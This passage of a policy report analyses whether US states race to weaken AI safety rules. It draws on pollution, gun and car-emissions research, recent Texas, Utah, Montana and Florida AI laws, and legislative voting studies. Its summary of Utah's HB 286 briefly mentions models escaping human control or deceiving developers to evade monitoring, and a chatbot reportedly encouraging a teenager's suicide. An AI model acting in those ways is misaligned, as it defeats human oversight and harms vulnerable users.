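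The example also fits open models poorly. A company that gives its weights away may earn little from Californians directly, so it would lose little by withdrawing from the state. Californians could still get copies from elsewhere, and so could anyone who wanted to attack California.

### Pollution rules and enforcement

Researchers have tested the race-to-the-bottom theory most thoroughly on pollution. Congress sets most of the standards and leaves much of the enforcement to the states, so a state that wants to please industry can inspect fewer plants or punish fewer violations without changing any law.

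Early results went against the theory. A survey published in 2001 found that a substantial number of states exceeded federal standards in a broad variety of clean-air programmes. Statistical analysis linked the stricter programmes to public demand and found no sign that states were weakening them under economic pressure. But a survey taken at one time is a poor way to detect a race to the bottom, because states could exceed the federal minimum and still be less strict than they would have been without competition.

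In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) tested more directly whether each state's yearly enforcement of federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000 responded to enforcement in the states it competed with for investment. In a race to the bottom, a state should ease off when its rivals are more lenient but not tighten up when they are stricter. Konisky found clear evidence that states reacted to one another, but not in this lopsided way.

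Konisky's other work from the same period had similar results. His doctoral research found that some states weakened their enforcement under competition while others strengthened it. A conference paper of his found modest evidence that states with smaller economies responded more to their rivals, but states that theory would class as vulnerable were not generally more likely to join a race.

In coal mining, by contrast, Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface-mining rules in response to regional competitors, which he took as support for a race to the bottom. Konisky and Woods later examined 35 years of enforcement of mining and air-pollution rules in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, and found robust evidence of the lopsided response that Konisky had not found in 2007.

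This later result deserves more weight than the earlier one because it covers more than twice as many years and one of its authors had previously reported the opposite. It establishes how states respond to each other but provides much less evidence about the damage. Konisky and Woods write only that the race may depress enforcement and could harm health and the environment.

Competition has also affected legislation. Many states have "no more stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) studied differences in when states adopted these laws and how broad they were, and found that economic competition between states was driving their spread. An AI version would be a state law that limited the state's AI rules to whatever Congress had passed, which at present would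 mean almost no rules for frontier AI.

The evidence on party is mixed. *The politics of environmental enforcement* found that inspection rates under hazardous-waste rules were lower on average under Democratic governors than under Republican ones. Governors of both parties responded to neighbouring states in the same way. Konisky and Woods, however, found that competition over mining enforcement was stronger during Republican presidencies. This may be because states compete harder when they expect less supervision from Washington.

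Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) studied environmental policy in 24 countries, most of them European, from 1970 to 2005. They found that standards rose under competition, in a clear race to the top, and that governments sought international harmonisation when competition was imminent. European governments could negotiate common standards through the European Union, but American states have no equally easy way to do so except through Congress.

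Existing coal mines and data centres can't move, but investors can choose which state to build the next one in. Pollution law is vulnerable to this competition because it mostly applies where a company operates, whereas a state can write an AI law that applies to any company selling there. However, the states in these studies were competing above federal minimum standards. Congress has set none for frontier AI, so if states did begin a race to weaken their rules, it could go further.

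### Guns and power plants

A strict state can suffer from its neighbours' leniency even when it loses no business to them. Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, used police data that trace guns recovered after crimes to the states they originally came from. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and the flows were larger between nearby states.

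Police in Illinois recovered more than 1,000 guns in 2009 that came from Indiana, the largest flow between any two states, according to Brown University (2011), Knight's employer at the time. Indiana has relatively weak gun laws and borders the Chicago area. The share of crimes that involved a gun also tended to be higher in states more exposed to weak laws elsewhere. This is weaker evidence than the tracing, because exposed states may differ from others in many ways. Police trace only some of the guns they recover, but the direction of the traffic is hard to explain unless the laws matter. A 2020 study again found that guns used in crimes flowed out of states with weaker laws.

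That study also found that the flow of guns fell by about two-thirds for every 1,000 kilometres of distance. Distance doesn't limit the spread of AI models, so in this respect the problem is worse for AI than for guns. Anyone in the country can use an online model from the day of its release, and published weights are as easy to get in Maine as in the developer's home town.

They overstate it in another respect, because Illinois has little power over an Indiana gun shop that sells only to people in Indiana, but it can set terms for any frontier developer that wants customers in Illinois. The gun comparison fits open models best, because a developer can't recall published weights, just as a gun dealer can't recall a pistol that has been resold several times.

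*Downwind and Out* identifies strategic siting of major air polluters in the United States, including power plants, in places where the wind carries much of the pollution out of the county or state. Both companies and regulators can take advantage of the boundaries between local and state authorities, because officials have few reasons to care about pollution once it has left their territory. A state that hosts an AI developer is in a similar position, since most potential victims of a serious accident live elsewhere. However, a power company can influence who is harmed by choosing where to build, while the location of a data centre has no effect on who suffers if somebody misuses the model.

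### California's car rules

Car emissions rules are the strongest precedent for a strict state leading the country. California regulated exhaust fumes before the federal government did. In 1967 Congress barred the other states from setting their own standards for new cars but allowed California to ask for permission to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards in place of the federal ones, as long as they copy them exactly, and more than a dozen have done so.

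Carmakers have therefore faced at most two sets of emission standards for new cars. For years some built one version for California and another for the other states, so a strict rule in a large market did not automatically become the national standard. California's standards spread as more states adopted them and federal regulators later set similar limits.

Trade can spread standards between countries too. In *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards*, Saikawa notes that the evidence is mixed for the usual expectation that countries will weaken costly rules to match the most permissive country. According to one study she discusses, countries adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, when their main export markets have done so. An exporter has to meet the rules of the countries it sells to, wherever its factory is, as the developer does in the worked example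 when the rule covers sales.

AI companies, like carmakers, would prefer to sell one product nationwide rather than redesign it for each state. The case for a single version may be even stronger for AI, because a company trains and tests a frontier model once. If California requires a test of whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, the same test covers the model used in Texas. But the company can easily switch off a feature for users in one state, which a carmaker can't do once the car has left the factory. So a rule about testing is much more likely to spread than a rule about what a chatbot may tell a teenager.

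Congress created the arrangement for cars and limited it to two standards, but no federal law limits the number of standards AI developers may face. The California effect in cars also always depended on federal consent, which Congress can withdraw. In 2025 Congress passed, and President Trump signed, resolutions to revoke the federal permission for several of California's newest vehicle rules, including its phase-out of new petrol cars, and California sued.

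### Party control and life expectancy

The discussion so far has left out which party runs each state, but the prediction about AI is that states will divide by party. The best general evidence on such divisions comes from Grumbach, who compiled data on 135 state policies from 1970 to 2014 and sorted them into 16 areas, such as taxes, abortion and the environment. Differences between states grew in every area. Party control was a poor predictor of changes in a state's policy before 2000, but became a better one afterward in 14 of the 16 areas.

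After 2000, full Republican control of a state went with a rise of about 0.75 percentage points in the share of residents without health insurance, and full Democratic control went with a similar fall. Other political scientists have judged the effect of party control on state policy to be modest, and even Grumbach's figures do not suggest that party control alone determines outcomes.

The two exceptions are education and criminal justice. The national parties held fairly similar positions on both during those years, and states run by either party opened charter schools and lengthened prison sentences. This matters for AI because it suggests that states divide over an issue when the national parties do, not just because one state has passed a controversial law. But Grumbach's data stop eight years before ChatGPT, so they can show only how quickly a new issue might divide the states.

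Montez, Beckfield and colleagues (2020), in *US State Policies, Politics, and Life Expectancy*, used Grumbach's data to test whether growing policy differences between states affected how long people live. They added tobacco taxes and a measure of how active each state was in making policy, for a total of 18 measures. Their statistical model compared each state with itself over time, so lasting differences between states such as Utah and Mississippi could not distort the result. They also adjusted for changes in the number of immigrants, who tend to live longer than people born in the US.

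More liberal policies were generally associated with longer lives, though liberal marijuana policies were associated with shorter ones. The most liberal tobacco policy was associated with about one more year of life than the most conservative, and the association for labour policy was similar in size. The model implies that American women would live 2.8 years longer and men 2.1 years longer if every state had the most liberal score on every measure.

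Montez and colleagues call these results associations and do not claim that they are causal. States that raised cigarette taxes, for example, may also have changed in ways that the model misses. Their most striking estimate is that life expectancy would have risen 25 per cent faster for women and 13 per cent faster for men between 2010 and 2014 if state policies had not changed, but neither difference was statistically significant. Some of the hypothetical totals also look strange, since men would lose 2.4 years if every state copied Oklahoma but only 1.9 years under the most conservative score on every policy. A few checks are reassuring. For example, laws that should not affect health, such as beer keg registration, showed no significant association with life expectancy.

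The gap in life expectancy between the longest-lived and shortest-lived states grew from 5.9 years in 1960 to 8.5 in 2022, according to Montez and Grumbach (2026) in *The Newest Federalism and Population Health*. They cite other researchers who studied working-age deaths and thought the most promising explanation was that rich states had adopted healthier policies and behaviour since the 1990s. If so, much of the gap opened because the leading states improved, whereas a race to the bottom would have pulled them down too. Montez and Grumbach also blame the erosion of federal minimum standards, such as the national minimum wage, which has lost much of its value to inflation.

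Life expectancy is the comparison in this section least like frontier AI. It involves no mobile producer or single national product, and most of the effects stay within the state. Massachusetts taxes cigarettes at $3.51 a pack and Tennessee at 62 cents, but Massachusetts smokers still get most of the benefit of their state's tax. Making a state's own AI developers take precautions does not protect its residents from models built elsewhere, unless the law also covers the companies that sell those models in the state.

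## What Republican-led states offered AI companies and what they enacted

A Republican-led state could act as a haven from AI safety rules only if it offered companies something they couldn't get in California. Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers in Texas, Montana, Utah and Florida throughout 2025 and 2026. Texas and Montana passed laws that companies had reason to welcome. In Utah and Florida, prominent Republicans tried to regulate AI more strictly, but other Republicans stopped them.

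### Invitations and the offers behind them

In 2025, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank, told companies leaving California that Texas would welcome them and promised "regulatory certainty", which can still involve rules. Congress was then considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The foundation wanted the ban narrowed because it would have blocked two Texas bills that the foundation considered a conservative model for other states. It said companies leaving states like California had helped shape those bills.

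State law and state money determine what AI companies are actually offered. One common offer is a regulatory sandbox, a programme that lets companies test products under relaxed rules and state supervision. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) created one. A company that joins can test an AI system for up to 36 months without the licence or registration that Texas would normally require, and the state can extend the test for good cause. During the test, neither the attorney general nor any state agency may punish the company for breaking a rule that the state has waived.

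In return, the company has to describe its system, assess the possible effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how it will limit any harm. It then reports every three months on performance, risks and feedback from users. The state can't waive the act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on building a system to encourage suicide.

This is useful to a start-up whose software does work that normally needs a licence, as in health care or finance, but very little use to a frontier developer. Texas doesn't require a licence to train a large model, so it has none to waive, and it can't waive the duties that California, New York and Illinois place on companies selling in those states.

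Utah also has a sandbox, called the Learning Lab. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* describes its main benefit as a "safe harbor", a documented record that a company acted in good faith under state guidance. According to Banta (2026), in *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, Utah's Office of AI Policy also studies the products being tested to find out where the state might need more rules. A company that joins may therefore get lighter treatment at first but help bring about stricter laws later.

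Montana enacted a "right to compute" in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) requires any government restriction on privately owning or lawfully using computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard, called strict scrutiny, is the hardest test American courts apply to a law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, had passed a narrower law in 2023 to protect Bitcoin miners.

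The test would matter if a Montana agency or town tried to limit the size of training runs. Preventing a mass-casualty attack is clearly a compelling interest, so the two sides would argue in court over whether the limit was necessary and no broader than it had to be. A duty to publish a safety plan would probably pass, because it hardly restricts anyone's use of a computer. The right is also set out in an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can amend it, and it does not bind Congress or California.

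The same Montana law contains a safety duty. An earlier draft required anyone who let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the system. This resembled the shutdown duty that critics of SB 1047 had attacked as a "kill switch", but it applied to the operator of a power plant or waterworks rather than the developer of a model. The milder final version, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires a reasonable risk-management policy, which the operator can write after the system is running.

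Tax breaks and power deals are tied to a particular building, wherever the company using it has its offices. Texas has exempted equipment in large data centres from state sales tax since 2013, long before anyone proposed a frontier-safety law. Utah hosts a $100 million computing initiative for small and mid-sized businesses, and in September 2026 Google agreed to buy geothermal power there for a possible data centre. A state can offer all of this and still regulate AI models strictly, as some Utah Republicans wanted to do.

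### How Texas narrowed its law

Texas started with one of the broadest AI bills in the country. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, just before Christmas 2024, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill mainly aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, meaning software that plays a substantial part in decisions about such things as jobs, loans, housing, medical treatment or parole. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* compares this first version to Colorado's 2024 law and the European Union's AI Act.

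Critics responded to the Texas bill much as they had to the Californian one. In *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* (Meyer, 2025), Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from Alphabet and Microsoft, called the bill state-level overreach and warned of a patchwork of state laws. Dean Ball complained that companies using frontier models would constantly be rewriting their compliance documents, because developers modify such models almost every month. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology largely supported the bill but thought it too weak. He expected companies to escape it by having an employee rubber-stamp whatever the software recommended.

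Capriglione's second bill, HB 149, dropped most of the duties on private companies. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025.

| Subject | First bill, December 2024 | Law, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination, intended or not | Ban on systems that a company builds or uses with intent to discriminate unlawfully |
| Assessments | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
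| Telling people about AI | Duty on companies whose high-risk systems deal with consumers | Duty on state agencies and health-care providers |
| Faulty systems | Developer must correct, withdraw or recall them at once | Company has 60 days to put a violation right after the attorney general's notice |
| Largest fines | $200,000 per violation and $40,000 a day | The same |

The law bans building or deploying an AI system that deliberately encourages suicide, violence or crime, or one whose sole purpose is to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. It also bars agencies from giving citizens "social scores". Its discrimination rule covers only intentional acts, a limit that K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) notes matched a 2025 executive order by President Trump.

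Several pressures probably contributed to the change. Davis Polk notes that it followed an earlier order on AI that Trump signed in January 2025. In IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, Capriglione said he had listened to industry and hadn't wanted the law to be too burdensome. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested that Texas might have scaled the bill back to persuade Congress not to ban state AI laws. That can explain only the late changes, because Capriglione says he had finished most of the work before Congress took up the ban. He opposed the ban, which he thought would produce thousands of court cases.

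Abbott signed the law with some reluctance. He wrote in his signing message that federal law was still unclear, and that if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell agencies to do whatever was necessary to protect the state's federal funding.

For frontier safety, the most important feature of the Texas act is its reliance on intent. Frontier developers don't build models to help terrorists. The danger is that somebody else will use a general-purpose model that way, and the act shields a developer from liability when another person puts its system to a forbidden use. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care in that situation. The Texas attorney general also can't seek a fine over a system before anyone deploys it, so the act does nothing about theft of a model's weights or risky use inside the laboratory.

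However, HB 1709 had not dealt with catastrophic risks either. It was an anti-discrimination bill, so the fact that Texas weakened it is poor evidence of what the state's legislators would do with a bill about testing models for dangerous abilities.

The act also doesn't reward companies for moving, because it applies to anyone who does business in Texas or makes a product that Texans use. It is like the rule on sales in the worked example above, except that here a Republican state is imposing it.

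### Utah's early law and the fate of HB 286

In 2024 Utah became the first state to pass a law aimed specifically at generative AI, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, signed it, and a Democratic representative praised it in the floor debate as forward-looking. The law required companies to tell customers, if asked, that they were dealing with AI, and it created the Office of AI Policy. Amendments in 2025 added stricter disclosure duties for sensitive conversations, such as those giving legal or medical advice.

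In January 2026, the Republican representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286 in Utah, a frontier-safety bill in the narrow sense. The bill, titled *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and put the main duties on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It defined a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The causes it listed were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human supervision, and models that escape human control.

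The bill would have required large developers to publish and follow a plan for these risks, and to publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. At least every three months, they would also have had to tell the state about risks from models they were using internally, which outsiders otherwise cannot see. Developers would have had 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life was in immediate danger. Reportable incidents would have included a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happened outside a test and clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

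HB 286 relied on publicity, whistleblower protection and fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. Unlike SB 1047, it did not ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. It also required a separate child-protection plan from large developers whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), the bill was inspired by the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

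On 27 January a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) recommended the bill by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting. On 12 February the White House sent a one-page memo that called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. UPR points out that the memo gave no legal reasons. Michael McKell, the Republican who sponsored the bill in the Senate, told reporters that the White House had concerns about national security but didn't explain them. Trump's executive order of December 2025 had made an exception for state laws on child safety, one of the bill's two subjects.

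The list of official actions that Better Utah reproduces shows that the Utah AI bill never left the House. The House set it aside on the floor, sent it back to the Rules Committee and filed it with the bills that had not passed. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates its failure to 6 March, the last day of the session. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) and PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) both report instead that the bill died in the Senate.

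Sources disagree about whether the House set the bill aside before or after the memo that is usually said to have killed it. UPR reports that the Republican majority leader moved to set the bill aside a few days after the memo. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) shows that the House set it aside on 5 February, a week before the memo, and KUER also reports that the bill had been stuck since early February. The memo can't have caused that first delay. The White House may still have caused it, since PYMNTS reports that federal officials privately urged Fiefia to drop the bill before they wrote the memo, or House leaders may have had their own doubts. The memo probably helps explain why the House never came back to the bill. Mike Schultz, the Speaker, said afterwards that he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the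 proposal.

AI bills in Utah also faced obstacles other than federal opposition that year. A separate bill on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as friends or partners, passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate.

After defying the White House, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary on 23 June and won by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Opposition from Washington clearly didn't stop him from winning, but a single primary can turn on many local matters, so the result doesn't prove that Utah Republicans want frontier regulation. He told KSL after the session that he would refine the bill with industry and others. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still treated as an open question whether he would bring a frontier bill to the Senate in 2027.

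Cox moved in the same direction. In February 2026 he said that states should be in charge of AI regulation, and he seemed much more concerned about sexualised chatbots for children than about how companies develop their models. By September he was asking for federal rules on model development. FOX 13's *Gov. Cox calls on AI framework* lists his proposals, including mandatory reports of serious incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluation throughout a model's development. HB 286 had only asked large developers to explain how they used outside evaluators. Cox wanted these rules to be a national minimum that states could exceed. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that other Republican governors were also calling for federal guardrails, while Trump dismissed concerns about AI as a hoax.

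### Florida's split between governor and House

Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, made an "AI Bill of Rights" one of his main aims for 2026. The bill dealt with consumer protection and child safety and had no provisions on frontier models. According to WLRN's *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026), it would have required companion chatbots to have a parent's consent to talk to a minor and to remind users that the chatbots weren't human. Parents could have kept their children from using AI tools at school. A company that failed to correct a violation within 45 days could have faced fines of $50,000. The bill would also have restricted the sale of personal data and the use of a person's AI-generated likeness, according to WPTV's *Not dead yet* (2026).

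The Senate passed the bill in the regular session, but the House never took it up. DeSantis put it on the agenda of a special session in April, and the Senate passed it again, 37 to 1. The only senator to vote against it, Republican Erin Grall, thought it was too weak. She objected that it gave people no right to sue and that its school provision would leave parents with less protection, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). No House member filed a matching bill, and Speaker Daniel Perez refused to consider the subject.

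Perez argued publicly that AI is a national security matter and that Trump had asked for the federal government to handle it. CBS News' *Florida House again rejects Gov. Ron DeSantis' AI, vaccine measures* quotes him agreeing with DeSantis about the need to protect children. He didn't argue that Florida would attract AI companies by not regulating them. The Trump administration had contacted him to discourage the bill, but he and DeSantis had also been feuding for more than a year, and the House rejected the governor's vaccine proposals on the same day, so it is hard to tell how much of the refusal was about AI. The leader of the House Democrats, Fentrice Driskell, shared the worry about a patchwork of state laws, so the argument in Florida didn't follow party lines.

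The House's position has since softened. Sam Garrison, the Republican in line to succeed Perez, supported Perez in April and hoped that Congress would act. In May, WPTV's *Advocates push Florida lawmakers to revive AI regulations after House blocks bill* reported that he thought the state might have to step in if Washington did not. When he became Speaker in November, he urged the House to treat the dangers of AI with urgency (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026, *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term*). DeSantis leaves office in January 2027, so someone else will have to champion any new bill.

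The White House opposed both Utah's frontier bill and Florida's chatbot bill, and Republican leaders in the two lower houses deferred to it, or at least found its opposition convenient. Competition for companies had little visible part in defeating either bill. White House opposition can leave a state with weak rules even if no company threatens to leave.

### Whether companies moved

Predictions that safety law would drive companies out of California are easy to find. In 2024 the technology trade group Chamber of Progress argued in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill would encourage companies to leave and let other states fill the gap. It emphasized the threat of prosecution most, because an early version of the bill made developers certify the safety of their models under penalty of perjury. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill, and Newsom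 then vetoed it, so nobody could test the rest of the prediction.

The argument came back in 2025 with California's SB 53. OpenAI warned legislators that the bill might do to AI what the state's 1970 environmental review law did to housing, where a modest requirement led to years of lawsuits. In *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, Albergotti (2025) speculated about how far lawmakers could go before their biggest source of tax revenue began to leave, and called it a game of chicken. Albergotti did not report any departures. Anthropic supported the bill because it would formalise what leading developers already did. A company that already writes safety plans would save very little by leaving the state to avoid having to write them.

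Some well-known technology companies have moved their headquarters from California to Texas, but the timing makes AI safety law an unlikely cause. Oracle announced its move in 2020 and Tesla in 2021, several years before California had a frontier AI bill. In July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the legislature, Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas. He cited a California law about gender identity in schools, and a month later he publicly supported SB 1047.

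An AI company's headquarters, research team and data centre can be in different states. Moving the headquarters may mean relocating only some executives and changing the address, while most engineers stay. Research staff are harder to move, because they have homes and families and can often find another job nearby. Their location also matters more for any rule that relies on inspections.

Data centres need land, electricity and a connection to the grid, which Texas can often supply more easily than the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI put the first large site of its Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, and kept its headquarters in San Francisco. The site brought Texas construction work and taxable property, but OpenAI still had to obey Californian law. New data centres in Republican-led states therefore don't show that companies are fleeing safety rules.

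Newsom's 2024 count, which put most of the leading AI companies in California, predates the state's first frontier law, so it can't be used to judge whether that law later drove companies away. But the industry had grown up in California despite the state's high taxes and expensive housing, even though Texas has no personal income tax. Being near skilled workers, investors and other companies seems to have been worth more than the money companies and their employees could have saved elsewhere. Publishing a safety plan probably costs little by comparison.

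None of these cases isolates the effect of safety law. A good test would compare companies that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't, such as developers with revenue just above and just below $500 million. It would check whether the first group moved more staff out of California after the law took effect. But only a handful of companies are large enough for the heaviest duties, so a single company's decision could change the result. The test would also miss threats to leave that worked, since companies don't have to move if legislators have already weakened the bill.

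## How legislators voted and what states passed

A few Republican leaders decided the fate of Utah's frontier bill and Florida's chatbot bill, so neither case shows how ordinary legislators in either party think about AI. Roll-call votes are better evidence because they record each legislator's choice. They show that the parties had started to divide over some kinds of AI bill before ChatGPT existed.

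### Roll calls from 2019 to 2022

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these votes. It used a database from the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association serving all the states' lawmakers. The database listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states had enacted only 27. The researchers found 32 final roll calls on these bills from 2019 onwards, with more than 1,700 individual votes.

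They measured party conflict with a "party unity" score, which is high when each party votes together and against the other. With each party's votes expressed as shares, the score is:

score = |(Democratic yes − Democratic no) − (Republican yes − Republican no)| ÷ 2

Suppose 90 per cent of Democrats vote for a bill and 10 per cent against, which gives 0.8, while 30 per cent of Republicans vote for it and 70 per cent against, which gives −0.4. The difference is 1.2 and the score is 0.6, the same as the gap between 90 and 30 per cent. A straight party-line vote scores 1, and a bill that both parties support equally scores 0. (The article's printed formula ignores the minus sign on each party's figure, which would give a party-line vote a score of 0. That is probably a misprint.)

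Votes on early AI bills showed little partisanship, but the average rose, and by the last year of the data AI votes were more partisan than the average vote on all subjects. After adjusting for differences between states and for party control, Parinandi and colleagues could not clearly tell whether AI was more or less partisan than other subjects, but they found that conflict over it had grown faster. The data include only 32 AI roll calls over four years, so two or three contentious votes near the end could account for much of the rise, as could a change in the kinds of bills that came to a vote.

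Party and ideology made a consistent difference to votes only on consumer-protection bills. Two coders read each bill and classed it as consumer protection if it aimed to protect the public from misuse of AI or to prevent discrimination. Most of the rest dealt with economic development. A Colorado bill limiting public agencies' use of facial recognition counted as consumer protection, while a Utah bill setting up research partnerships between universities and companies did not. On consumer-protection bills, the statistical model put the chance of a yes vote at 99.8 per cent for a Democrat and 84 per cent for a Republican, and conservative legislators were less likely to vote yes than others in their own party.

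This is roughly what one would expect from older disputes. A consumer-protection bill restricts what companies or agencies can do, often to prevent racial discrimination, and the parties have disagreed about business regulation and civil rights for decades. A development bill pays for research or training, which legislators of either party can take credit for in their districts.

Even so, most Republicans voted for the consumer-protection bills. That is partly because leaders seldom hold a final vote on a bill they expect to fail, so the data leave out bills that were blocked earlier by party disagreement. Party was also a poor predictor of which states passed AI laws. There was weak evidence that full Democratic control made a law more likely, and stronger evidence that states passed fewer AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high.

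### What turns an AI bill into a party fight

Jacobson and colleagues looked more closely at five state laws from the same years, grouping them into four cases. The cases show how the four triggers of party conflict mentioned earlier work in practice.

Idaho's 2019 law shows the effect of defining the problem differently. The first version of the bill required proof that software used to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial was free of bias, and supporters warned of racial discrimination. One legislator denied that the software considered race or nationality. A defence lawyers' group thought the cash bail system was the real injustice and called the bill a "solution in search of a problem". The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then dropped the bias requirement and argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence. The amended bill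 opened the software's documentation to the public, with no exception for trade secrets, and a Republican legislature passed it unanimously.

A 2019 Illinois law, supported by both parties, required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants. The amendment carried no penalty, and one Republican defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, and opponents complained about the burden on small businesses. Unlike the 2019 law, the amendment also dealt with race, so the stricter requirement may not have been the only reason for the opposition.

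Different groups took part in the debates over the two Colorado laws. In 2021 the state required insurers to test their pricing software for discrimination. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against the bill or asked for large exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

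The next year Colorado restricted facial recognition in schools and policing. All six academics who testified supported the bill. Only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Police witnesses were divided. Republicans also split this time, and some who had spoken strongly against the insurance bill voted for this one.

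Business lobbying can lead Republicans to support regulation. In Idaho, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds helped draft a bill to regulate software that recommended releasing defendants, because the software threatened the companies' business.

The facial recognition bill also shows that the choice of policy field can matter. Because it covered schools as well as police, legislators did not treat it simply as a crime bill. In Idaho, a civil liberties witness described a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. That helped persuade sceptics that the bill was about government use of technology in general. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping", in which supporters of a new policy look for the existing field where it will meet the least resistance.

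Four cases cannot show which trigger matters most, because several tend to occur together. Colorado's insurance bill, for example, was about racial discrimination, regulated private companies, set industry against civil rights groups and belonged to a field where the parties already disagreed. All five bills became law, so the study cannot show how often party conflict stops an AI bill. Its support for the roll-call study is not fully independent, since both include Colorado's facial recognition bill.

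Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed legislators, in late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five per cent of those who replied wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Seventy per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern.

The parties disagreed much more about what government should do. Among Democrats, 67 per cent chose formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted government to monitor AI and offer incentives, and 8 per cent would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building government expertise in AI. Governments need this expertise to check what developers report under frontier-safety laws.

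Opinions also varied with the use of AI:

| Use of AI | Democrats who thought the risks outweighed the benefits | Republicans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Policing and defence were partisan subjects long before AI, while online recommendations and self-driving cars were not. This supports the idea that the politics of AI follow the existing politics of the field where it is used.

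Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a duty to notify people because it cost business little and implied approval of the technology, while Democrats could accept it as a first step towards a stricter rule. If so, the agreement would break down once a legislature proposed the stricter rule, as began to happen in Illinois.

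Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted for the survey replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. The 129 respondents came from 44 states, but none were from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all legislators, and only about 43 respondents were Democrats. A sample this small could easily miss a real party difference of ten points, so the apparent agreement between the parties on starting at once is weaker evidence than the 29-point gap over formal regulation.

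The questionnaire had no question about catastrophic harm from advanced models. The closest question was whether companies should have to assess the risks of certain AI products. Forty-five per cent of legislators would have supported such a law, again with no significant difference between the parties.

### Why the counts of bills and laws disagree

Since 2023, several groups have counted AI bills or laws, and they seem to contradict one another about which party's states are ahead. Much of the disagreement arises because they counted different things.

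Democratic states have introduced the most AI bills. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 bills for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*. The most active states either leaned Democratic and had young populations, or were rich and had Democratic governors. States with Republican-leaning electorates tended to be less active.

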